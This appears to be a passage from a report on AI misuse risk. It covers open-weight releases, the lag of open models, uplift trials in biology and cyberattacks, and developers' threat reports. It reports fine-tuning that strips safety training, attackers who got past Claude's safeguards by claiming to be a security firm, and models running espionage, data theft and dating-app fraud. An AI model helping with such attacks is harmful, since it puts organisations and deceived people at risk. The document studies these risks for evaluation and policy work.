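Fine-tuning services carry a risk, so a developer can't assume that a model is safe merely because its weights are private. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers used fine-tuning to weaken the safety training of both GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, and Llama 2, an open-weight one. The paper argues that restricting open weights therefore leaves the underlying vulnerability untouched, but it overlooks the developer's remaining options. A developer that discovers a harmful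 fine-tuned version on its own servers can delete it, close the account and tighten its checks on training data. It can also keep screening the model's answers with separate filters, which the customer's training does not change.

With closed access, a developer can also give different users different functions, including more powerful ones for vetted users. After testing models with ABC-Bench, Liu and colleagues suggested that developers restrict all users' access to help with evading DNA screening, but offer tiered access to help with DNA design and laboratory robots. With open weights, every user gets the same model, so a developer that wants to withhold an ability has to remove it from the weights before release, and users might still be able to restore it.

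Open weights can also make repeated attempts cheaper. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimated that a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one run with Claude. The extra attempts help only on tasks that DeepSeek's model sometimes completes, and it got less far through The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which never completed it.

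Developers cannot withdraw a model once its weights are public, which matters most when someone discovers a danger after release. Suppose a model adds 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and its developer learns this after one year. If the model is hosted and the developer shuts it down, the added chance stops growing. If the weights are public and nothing else changes, the added chance grows to about 4.9% over ten years. It could be lower if defences improve, or higher if better scaffolds make the model more dangerous. For this reason, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) particularly emphasises what developers do before an open release.

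### The case for evidence before restriction

Open weights also have large benefits, which a restriction would sacrifice. People can run an open-weight model without sending private data to its developer, adapt it to their work, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Researchers can study its internal workings, as AISI does in some of its own safety research.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that critics of open release had often shown only that a model could help with something harmful. They proposed a six-step assessment in which an analyst identifies the threat, establishes how serious it is without open models, and examines existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence of marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add, asks how easily society could defend against it, and states the uncertainties and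 assumptions.

The added risk from open models can differ greatly by type of harm. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues judged that the added risk from automated discovery of software flaws was low at the time, because people already had other tools and defenders could use the models too. But they found a considerable added risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent, against which defences were weak. They concluded that existing research was generally insufficient to establish the added risk of open models.

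The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reached a similar position in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report required by Executive Order 14110. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out in future. It advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it against indicators of risk, and be ready to act, including by restricting access to weights.

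People who emphasise irreversibility object that the evidence may come too late. If a developer releases weights while the risk is uncertain and it proves to be high, later restrictions can prevent only future releases. Mistakenly withholding a model is easier to correct, because the developer can release it later. This argument is strong for a severe harm such as an engineered epidemic and weaker for harms like fraud, which leave time to respond.

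### How far open models trail

Both sides' arguments rely on how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that this lag had averaged four months since January on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. To measure the lag on a given day, Epoch took the best open-weight model and counted back to the most recent date when the leading model of the time was not significantly better. When it instead required the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher than the leading model's, the lag rose to six months.

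AISI measured cyber skills in July, using 70 short tasks and its simulated networks. It found that open models lagged by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025.

| What the testers measured | Lag of the leading open-weight model |
|---|---|
| General capability, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average, or 6 by the stricter method |
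| General capability of GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 (CAISI) | About 6 months |
| Short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 (AISI) | 4 months |
| Simulated network attacks, GLM-5.2 (AISI) | Just under 7 months |
| Cyber capability of GLM-5.3, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |

The true lag in general capability may be longer. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively for public ones, and that closed developers sometimes keep their best models unreleased. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. However, AISI made no special effort to draw out the open models' best performance and thinks it slightly underestimated their capability.

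An open model's disadvantage for an attacker may be smaller than any of these figures. CAISI measured the American models' capabilities with their external filters switched off, but the public versions have them on. GLM-5.2 is months behind those models in capability, yet a user who runs it privately faces no filter. It could therefore be more useful for tasks that the closed models block.

A short lag also weakens the case for withholding any one model. In the invented example above, if another developer would publish an equally dangerous model six months later anyway, withholding the first one would reduce the risk by only about 0.25 percentage points. This reasoning fails if the second developer releases its model only because the first one did. It also does not support publishing a model that is well ahead of all other open ones.

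The delay may still be valuable if defenders use it. AISI describes it as time for people with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. That time is limited even for a known flaw. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had used published security fixes for six Firefox releases to build working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release.

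*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes the gap between release dates from the time an attacker needs to switch models and the time before anyone carries out an attack or deploys a fix. Withholding weights can also delay defenders. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a hospital cannot change tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

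The 2026 measurements suggest that who should have to provide evidence depends on the model being released. If a model clearly trails existing open ones even after worst-case fine-tuning, it is reasonable to require evidence of marginal risk before restricting it. Asking the developer for evidence of safety first is justified when a model would put a severe new danger within reach of many more people, because published weights cannot be recalled. Developers can gain time to collect that evidence by offering a hosted version before publishing the weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. Moonshot planned a gap of only eleven days, which was enough for the institutes to run a small set of cyber tests but would leave little time for a study like OpenAI's.

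## Trials with human participants

Tests of a model alone leave out the person who would misuse it. That person has to ask useful questions, notice wrong answers and do whatever work the model can't. An uplift trial includes these steps. It compares how well people do a task with a model to how well similar people do it without one.

### How an uplift trial works

Researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups. The treatment group can use the model, while the control group usually has only the internet. Both groups get the same task and time limit. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ from people who don't. For example, they may be more enthusiastic, which could be mistaken for an effect of the model.

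Nobody can responsibly ask volunteers to make a weapon, so researchers use a proxy, a harmless task that needs similar skills. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) lists what a good proxy needs. It must be safe even when a beginner makes mistakes, resemble something a realistic attacker would do, and produce a result that doesn't depend on an observer's opinion. It should have segments that people can attempt separately, so that researchers can see where they fail. It should also be hard enough that few people in the control group finish, because a trial can't detect much benefit from AI if most people succeed without it. A trial also can't detect much benefit if almost nobody finishes the task even with AI.

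Graders should not know which group produced each piece of work. Participants will know which group they are in, because there is no convincing placebo for a chatbot, and this may affect how hard they try.

Researchers can report uplift as a difference or as a ratio. Increases in the success rate from 1% to 5% and from 60% to 64% are both gains of four percentage points, but the first multiplies the success rate by five, while the second raises it by only about 7%. The formula for marginal risk uses the difference, s − s₀, but many trials emphasise the ratio, which can look dramatic when few people in the control group succeed.

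### What the control group determines

The same model can look very helpful or useless depending on what the control group is allowed to use.

| What the control group has | What the trial measures |
|---|---|
| Neither the internet nor AI | The benefit of AI, including facts that any search engine would find |
| The internet without AI | The benefit of AI beyond ordinary search |
| The internet and an older model | What the new model adds to the AI that people already have |
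| The same model without one tool | What that tool adds |

Anthropic gives its control groups internet access because the internet is the most easily accessible alternative to AI. Without it, a model with built-in search would get credit for finding pages that its users could have found on their own.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on biology problems that people can solve at a computer. For one virus design problem, they gave every participant the published paper that described the key method. Participants with only the internet averaged 58% and those who also had language models averaged 53%, which was not a meaningful difference. The group with models did better on the other seven sets of tasks. Zhang and colleagues suspect that handing out the paper removed the need to search for it, which was where the models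 would have helped most. They can't be sure, because they accidentally left out part of the instructions for this problem and some models refused to help.

A control group without AI is also becoming unrealistic. Search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, so researchers have to block them or tell participants to avoid them. Few real attackers would work under such a restriction. In its 2026 trials of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic therefore stated that its baseline was the tools available in 2023, when AI models were much weaker. A fixed baseline shows how much risk has accumulated over many releases, but not how much one release adds. If an old model and a new one both triple people's success compared with the internet alone, the new one adds nothing for people who already have the old one.

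### Written plans and answers

The early trials found little benefit from AI. In 2024 RAND, a US research institute, had 15 small teams plan a biological attack, some with a language model and the internet and some with the internet alone. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in quality, according to a comparison of studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* describes a trial of GPT-4 at about the same time, with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Those with the model gave slightly more accurate and complete answers, but the gains could have been due to chance.

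In a 2025 trial that directly affected the release of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources. The other groups also had a Claude model without safeguards, with extended reasoning and a research tool, so the trial measured the combined effect of the model and its tools. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans against a list of key steps. The average score was 25% with the internet alone, 42% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% with Claude Opus 4, but every participant made critical mistakes.

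In its threat analysis, Anthropic treated an improvement of up to 2.8 times as acceptable and one of five times as a significant additional risk. The improvement with Opus 4 was 2.53 times, which Anthropic thought was too close to the limit to rule out the danger. It released the model with stricter protections, a step it called "precautionary and provisional" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*).

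This caution was reasonable, because the ratio depended heavily on a handful of people in the control group. If they had averaged 20%, the same score for Opus 4 would have been an improvement of 3.15 times, which is over the limit. The upper threshold had a different problem. With the control group at 25%, even perfect plans would have been an improvement of only four times, so no model could have reached five. (Anthropic's alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also out of reach if it means the difference between the scores.)

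Such trials were unusual among developers at the time. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and listed a trial only for Anthropic.

The study by Zhang and colleagues was broader, with 57 novices, eight sets of tasks and up to 13 hours allowed for the longest tasks. Participants in the treatment group could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from partway through, Claude Opus 4. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.4.

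On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% without models and 28% with them, while expert virologists scored 22%. Novices with models also beat the experts on two of the three other tests with expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use AI. Also, only ten of the 57 people in the sample, none with a scientific background, answered the written questions. The other 47, who could program, typically did one coding task each.

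Anthropic's trials of Mythos Preview in April 2026 tested people with more training. Biologists with PhDs but no experience of biological weapons had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. The graders' marking scheme listed 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

| Who wrote the protocol | Number of protocols | Average critical errors |
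|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview as an agent, without a biologist | 5 | 4.0 |

Biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than a control group of six who had only the internet. No protocol was complete, and the best had two critical errors. Results were worse with Opus 4.6 than with the older Opus 4.5, but probably not because the model had become less capable, since the groups were small and participants in the Opus 4.5 trial could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three.

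AISI reported that non-experts were almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus with AI than with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

### Work in a laboratory

A good protocol is useful only if someone can carry it out. Romero-Severson and colleagues tested this ability in ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done laboratory biology. Participants had to get bacteria to produce proinsulin, a harmless protein from which the body makes insulin. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. After a second attempt, four people in the ChatGPT group and three in the internet-only group had succeeded.

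Such a small trial can't show whether AI helped. Even if the model made no difference, random assignment would put at least three of the four first-time successes in the AI group about 26% of the time. An expert also helped people who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap by the second attempt. The observations are more informative than the scores. In preliminary sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak repeatedly told people to press a red button that the equipment didn't have.

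*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues had overestimated this trial's results. Its 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and had almost no laboratory experience. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They received laboratory safety training but no technical instruction, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

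The 77 people in the treatment group could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The 76 people in the control group could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked. All participants received four hours of training in how to use language models before the researchers assigned the groups. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

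The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, these represent the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) completed all three, so AI brought no detectable improvement.

AI seemed to help more with partial progress. In cell culture, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also succeeded about six days earlier on average. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

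After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined data from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). This range includes no effect and some reduction in success, but makes a large benefit per task unlikely. For a risk estimate, the upper end matters more than the failure to find a significant difference, since the trial was too weak to rule out a moderate benefit. The team had expected 19% of the control group to finish the core tasks. At the much lower rate they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

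AISI's account of its own work is more worrying. According to Transformer, AISI found that novices with access to AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. This is consistent with the larger trial, in which some novices also succeeded. The two would conflict only if AISI had found that far more people succeeded with AI than with the internet alone.

### Cyberattacks

In cybersecurity, the proxy can be much closer to the real task, because breaking into a practice computer takes the same skills as breaking into a real one. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes a trial with 157 people that AISI commissioned RAND to run. Participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of linked challenges. Half had AI models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half had none.

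AI did not significantly increase the number of people who completed a whole chain. Almost nobody finished the harder chains with or without it. On the easiest chain, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among people with technical backgrounds. Novices gained most on the opening questions. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them some basic skills and the motivation to keep going, rather than making them better at every step.

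Safeguards slowed participants down. Half of those with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups. In the biology study by Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, about 90% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. Trials that switch safeguards off, as Anthropic's did, show what a model could do for someone who has found a jailbreak or removed its refusals. If the safeguards stay on, the result already includes some of their effect, so multiplying that result by the chance of getting past them would count that effect twice.

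RAND then gave the same challenges to the agent Claude Code, using the newer models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). Each challenge took the agent less than an hour, and all of them together cost under $20. The researchers put no meaningful cyber knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only when a process got stuck. In the original trial, participants had eight hours and almost never completed the harder challenges.

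The improvement came from stronger models and from using them as agents. The 2025 participants had chatbots and had to carry out the attack themselves, while Claude Code carried it out for its user. RAND didn't test the 2025 models as agents, so its results don't show how much each change contributed. RAND also didn't test a new group of novices. Someone who wouldn't think of installing an agent, or who would give up when it stalled, might do worse than the researchers.

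### Why the results differ

The type of task probably explains most of the difference in results between the two large biology studies. Both tested novices and offered models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the laboratory result can't simply be due to weaker AI. A novice can copy a correct answer onto a written test without understanding it, but laboratory work requires them to recognise healthy cells and keep samples free of contamination. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because videos can show hand movements that text can only describe.

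Models also helped more with some laboratory tasks than with others. They gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for DNA materials sooner than the control group did but were no more likely to request the right ones. Biology software might have helped here, so the trial doesn't show how well novices would do with a better set of tools.

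The two trials also measured success differently. Anthropic's graders gave partial credit, so a plan could score 63% and still be certain to fail. On the laboratory trial's main outcome, participants who grew the cells and assembled the DNA but couldn't produce the virus got no credit. Even if AI helped people equally in both trials, the trial that gave partial credit would show a larger effect.

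Stronger models improve results more on written work. In Anthropic's weapons-planning trial, participants with Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 1.53 times as high as those with only the internet. The ratio was 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. There appears to be no published laboratory trial of similar size with a model from 2026, so nobody knows whether the trend holds for physical work.

Participants' skill with AI also limits what a trial can find. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices using models often did worse than the models alone. On one test of molecular biology, the novices scored 25%, while the best model scored 49% by itself. Novices evidently rejected some good answers or failed to ask for them. They did better than the models on Humanity's Last Exam, which might suggest that a person adds something on more open questions. But a few participants had found questions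 from that exam online, so this result is hard to trust, even though the researchers stopped collecting data on the exam early.

More practice may not close this gap. In the laboratory trial, people who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells, and 40% of the treatment group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. Agents may reduce the problem by leaving fewer decisions to the user. When writing a protocol, Mythos Preview made about as many critical errors alone as biologists made with its help, so the biologists' own skill hardly seemed to matter for that task. An agent can't make the same difference at a laboratory bench unless its user has suitable robots.

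### Whether novices or skilled people gain more

RAND's cyber trial suggests that novices gain more, though the estimates are uncertain. Results from a hacking competition with 958 human teams and 120 teams using AI agents also suggest this. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human teams overall, but at only 1.69 times the rate among the top 5%. Nobody assigned these teams at random, so the teams with AI agents may have been better prepared in other ways.

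The gap was narrower at the top because the best human team solved all 36 challenges, so AI could not have raised its score. AI could still have saved it time. Hack The Box, the training company that ran the competition, found that elite teams with AI finished challenges three to four times faster. A real attacker with that advantage could attack more targets, which a success rate does not measure.

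Biology provides some evidence for the opposite view. In OpenAI's GPT-4 trial, access to the model raised experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and students' by 0.25, although neither gain was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience in biology changed how much AI helped people grow cells. But their trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory work, so it compared only people with little or no such experience.

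A novice and an expert can get the same amount of help from AI and end up with very different chances of success. Suppose AI removes two critical errors from anyone's protocol. A novice who would have made six errors now makes four and still fails, while a trained biologist who would have made two now makes none and succeeds. Graders would score both as having improved equally, but only the biologist has become dangerous. As models improve, they are therefore likely to enable people who were already close to succeeding before those who were far from it.

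*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that trials with novices measure the wrong thing, because help for experts matters more and will come first. The post is right about timing, but it doesn't settle which group adds more risk, because novices are far more numerous and people who can already succeed gain little. Help may make the most difference to people with skill in a neighbouring field, such as a laboratory biologist who has never worked with viruses.

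Several of Anthropic's expert testers similarly found that Mythos Preview helped most in areas the user knew little about, and they valued its ability to combine literature from different disciplines. One cautioned that this impression could be misleading, because people are worse at spotting errors outside their own field. In a separate trial, the model elaborated on participants' unworkable ideas without challenging them. An experienced user might notice that an idea was unworkable before spending months on it.

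By June 2026, Anthropic believed that Mythos 5, a later model, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. A controlled trial of experienced biologists using AI in a laboratory would best test this belief, but none seems to have been published.

### What a trial can miss

Average results from a few dozen people are little help in predicting how well a rare, exceptional person would do. None of the 12 biologists with Mythos Preview wrote a complete protocol, but even if 22% of such biologists could, a group of 12 would include none of them about 5% of the time. If AI enabled one novice in a hundred to complete the core laboratory tasks, a group of 77 would include no such novice 46% of the time. These exceptions matter most when millions of people have access.

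Volunteers also differ from attackers, in ways that could bias a trial in either direction. In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, and forbade them to study the tasks at home. A determined attacker could keep going for a year, recruit a friend with the right skills and choose whichever model worked best. On the other hand, the researchers gave participants a fully equipped laboratory. An attacker would have to find premises, obtain materials without raising suspicion and join all the steps together, none of which the trial tested.

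Trials also take so long that their results describe old models. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published it the following February. RAND's cyber trial ended in January 2026, and by the time it appeared in May, publicly available agents could already solve the challenges that had defeated its participants. A null result from such a trial is therefore weak evidence that a newer model is safe. If a trial finds a clear benefit, later models will probably help people at least as much unless their developers restrict them.

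Developers get results sooner by running small trials before release, as Anthropic does, but a few unusual participants can change the outcome of a small trial. In September 2026, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's case for Claude Mythos 5.1, urged the company to run larger evaluations with people. Repeating a trial's tasks, as RAND did with its cyber challenges, is a cheaper way to keep the findings up to date. This works for attacks an agent can carry out by itself, but for laboratory work, researchers would need to recruit people again.

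## Observation of deployed systems: who has access and what they do

Developers who run a model on their own servers can search their records for misuse, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all publish accounts of what they find. These accounts mainly help estimate two factors in the risk formula: how many people have access, and what share of them attempt harm. Trials with volunteers can't show how many people want to misuse a model, or what those people do once they have it.

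### Does misuse grow with the number of users?

ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in 2023 and 1.2 billion in September 2026. If the share of malicious users stayed the same, there are now twelve times as many of them. Their number may have grown more slowly, because criminals often try new technology early and later users may include proportionally fewer of them. It may also have grown faster, because models that can carry out an attack attract people who had no use for the chatbots of 2023, and because criminals sell ready-made tools to one another.

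The total number of users is a poor measure of misuse risk on its own, as an invented example shows. Suppose that one in 100,000 of a service's first 100 million users was malicious, and the developer stopped half of the malicious users before they did harm, leaving 500. The service then grows to 1.2 billion users while the malicious share halves. If the developer now stops 90% of malicious users, 600 remain, only a fifth more than before. If it still stops only half, 3,000 remain. The risk also depends on their skill and resources, because 600 professional spies are much more dangerous than 600 petty scammers.

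User totals are also a poor measure of how many people use a system. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, describes an account run by a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Conversely, Anthropic attributes more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to a single company, Alibaba.

One user with agents can do far more harm than one with a chatbot could in 2023, so harm can grow even when the number of malicious users does not. In 2026, a lone political hacker used Claude-based agents in a campaign against 42 organisations.

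### Misuse that developers have found

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed what it believed was the first large cyberattack run mostly by AI. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attack to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic labels GTG-1002. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the work by itself. The attackers got past its safeguards by convincing it that they were a security firm doing defensive tests.

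Three months earlier, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) had described less sophisticated actors. One was a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware that AI had written. Another was a hacker who used Claude Code to steal data and demand payment for it. The hacker's scheme affected at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, with demands of $75,000 to $500,000 (The Japan Times, 2025).

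The 2026 report contains a wider range of cases. The table shows some of them.

| Who | Role of the model and its tools | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies, probably working for the state | Automated workflows in Claude Code handled most stages of the operation | More than 20 organisations targeted; email records stolen from at least eight |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group | Agents searched for stolen passwords and keys, then extracted data | Data taken from about 200 customers of one software company |
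| Chinese-speaking group that included two computing undergraduates | Teams of agents did reconnaissance and searched for software flaws | About 50 organisations targeted; student data stolen from an education company |
| One French-speaking political hacker | Agents did reconnaissance and checked findings, and the model helped to write attack software | Internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets |
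| App studio in China | Claude played thousands of fictional people on dating apps | At least 25,000 people deceived within two weeks |

Anthropic concludes that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Google made a similar claim in a September report (Townsend, 2026, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, SecurityWeek).

The cases better support the narrower conclusion that people with some skill used AI to do the work of a larger team. The Russian spies look like professionals, and the ShinyHunters group was already known for large thefts. One of the Chinese students had been an intern at a security company. The French-speaking hacker worked alone, but built custom software and knew how to run a long campaign. The ransomware seller is the clearest example of AI enabling someone to do something beyond their own ability.

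Even for the skilled actors, the estimate of how much AI helped is Anthropic's own judgement. The company considers how much faster, wider or deeper an operation became, but it has no control group of similar attackers working without Claude. One unusually persistent person with older tools might have been able to run a campaign that supposedly needed a team.

The evidence about tools is more direct, because Anthropic can see how people connect its model to other software. In most of the cyber operations, agents carried out or coordinated the attack, while people picked the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. Some attackers built their own scaffolding and others downloaded it. The company reports that several operations used or adapted PentAGI, a public program for testing network security.

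These agents mainly made attacks faster and more numerous. In one of the ShinyHunters intrusions, the attackers went from one stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. The attackers mostly relied on familiar weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and unpatched software. These cases are some evidence against the SaferAI cyber risk study's finding that the number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause of the added losses.

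More automation did not always mean more harm, however. Anthropic notes that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described a more advanced use. Criminals planned to attack many organisations at once through a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. Google had high confidence that an AI model had helped them find and exploit it. The attack code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, both typical of AI-written code. The flaw let attackers skip a second login check, but they still needed a valid password. Google alerted the software's maker and may have prevented the attack.

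### Large output, small effect

An influence campaign can use a model to produce a large amount of material without causing much harm. Anthropic found a French advertising company that had used Claude to run about 70 fake news sites. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little visible response. Anthropic placed the campaign in category two on the Breakout Scale, which ranks the reach of such campaigns from one to six.

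OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports a similar result. Two groups, probably in China, used ChatGPT to write comments and draw cartoons criticising American data centres and tariffs. Most of the posts OpenAI found got little or no engagement, and OpenAI put the activity in category one.

One campaign reached category four. A Russian-speaking person in the Central African Republic used Claude to write material for a local radio station, which broadcast it every day. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had founded the station in 2017, according to an investigation that Anthropic cites. Unlike the fake news sites, the station already had an audience.

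Writing is therefore probably not what limits most influence campaigns. A model that makes articles cheaper to produce does little for a campaign if nobody reads them, but it could help an organisation that already owns a radio station or a popular website much more.

Fraud can be profitable without reaching a wide audience because each victim can bring in money. A dating-app studio sent about 2.4 million messages through Claude in two weeks. The apps' users paid for messages, so the studio could earn money from each conversation. It also hired real people for the video calls that the model couldn't make, with about one real profile for every three artificial ones.

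### What the reports leave out

Threat reports contain only cases that a developer detected and chose to publish. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel it has found, rather than typical misuse, so they don't show what most malicious users do. Google found that attackers most often used language models for research and troubleshooting, as other users do.

Careless attackers are also easier to detect. One of the ShinyHunters affiliates exposed the address of a server and several passwords. Attackers who leave fewer traces are less likely to appear in a report, and they may be the most capable. Anthropic similarly argues that in biology, an openly stated wish to cause harm suggests an unsophisticated user, since a more sophisticated one can present the same work as vaccine research.

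Some harmful projects consist entirely of requests that look harmless. One Claude user was buying restricted goods for Russia's government and defence industry. The user asked for price quotes, supplier lists and contract documents, and Anthropic found these requests hard to distinguish from ordinary business.

A developer also sees only its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that attackers sometimes use different models for different parts of an operation. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation, another company's model for images and a third for short replies, so each company could see only a fraction of the scheme unless the others shared what they knew. Google did not believe that the criminals with the zero-day had used its own model, Gemini, so it learned of AI's role only from the code. When someone runs an open-weight model privately, there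 may be no record of its use.

The mix of cases may also reflect what each company looks for. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) contains four case studies of covert influence and two of scams. Anthropic's 2026 report gives more space to cyberattacks and includes five biological cases. Alternatively, criminals might prefer Claude for hacking, perhaps because of Claude Code.

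Most reports give counts without the denominator needed to calculate a rate. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks disrupted and reported since February 2024. That is about two a month, which seems low for a service of ChatGPT's size, but it includes only the networks OpenAI caught. The total would be about 80 if OpenAI caught half of them and about 4,000 if it caught one in a hundred. A network can also be anything from a few accounts to a large organisation.

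The same problem affects claims about growth. The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described productivity gains for attackers. The May edition described AI use on an "industrial scale", and the November edition said in its title that agentic activity had crossed "a significant threshold". The change in tone probably reflects a real change in what attackers do, because Anthropic describes the same move toward agents, but it doesn't show how many more people are attacking. A company that doubles its team of investigators could report twice as many cases even if misuse hasn't changed.

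Anthropic came closer to a systematic count when it searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it considered adversarial. It found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for both good and harm. Searching a defined group over a defined period is better than collecting striking cases, but this search could cover only users whose institutions Anthropic had identified.

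### Access limits as a natural comparison

Developers offer different models to different people under different rules. This lets researchers roughly compare misuse across models, although they can't assign access at random. Anthropic found misuse of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which are widely available. It found no misuse of Fable or the Mythos class, its most capable models, except for one case of illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's answers without permission).

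This is encouraging but weak evidence that the restrictions work. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so it was available for only the last part of the period. Mythos had few users, and a small group would probably contain no malicious users even without vetting. If 10,000 people have access and one person in a million is malicious, there is a 99% chance that none of the 10,000 is malicious. Misuse could also have gone unnoticed. If there were 20 malicious users and Anthropic had a one-in-ten chance of catching each, there is a 12% chance that it would catch none of them.

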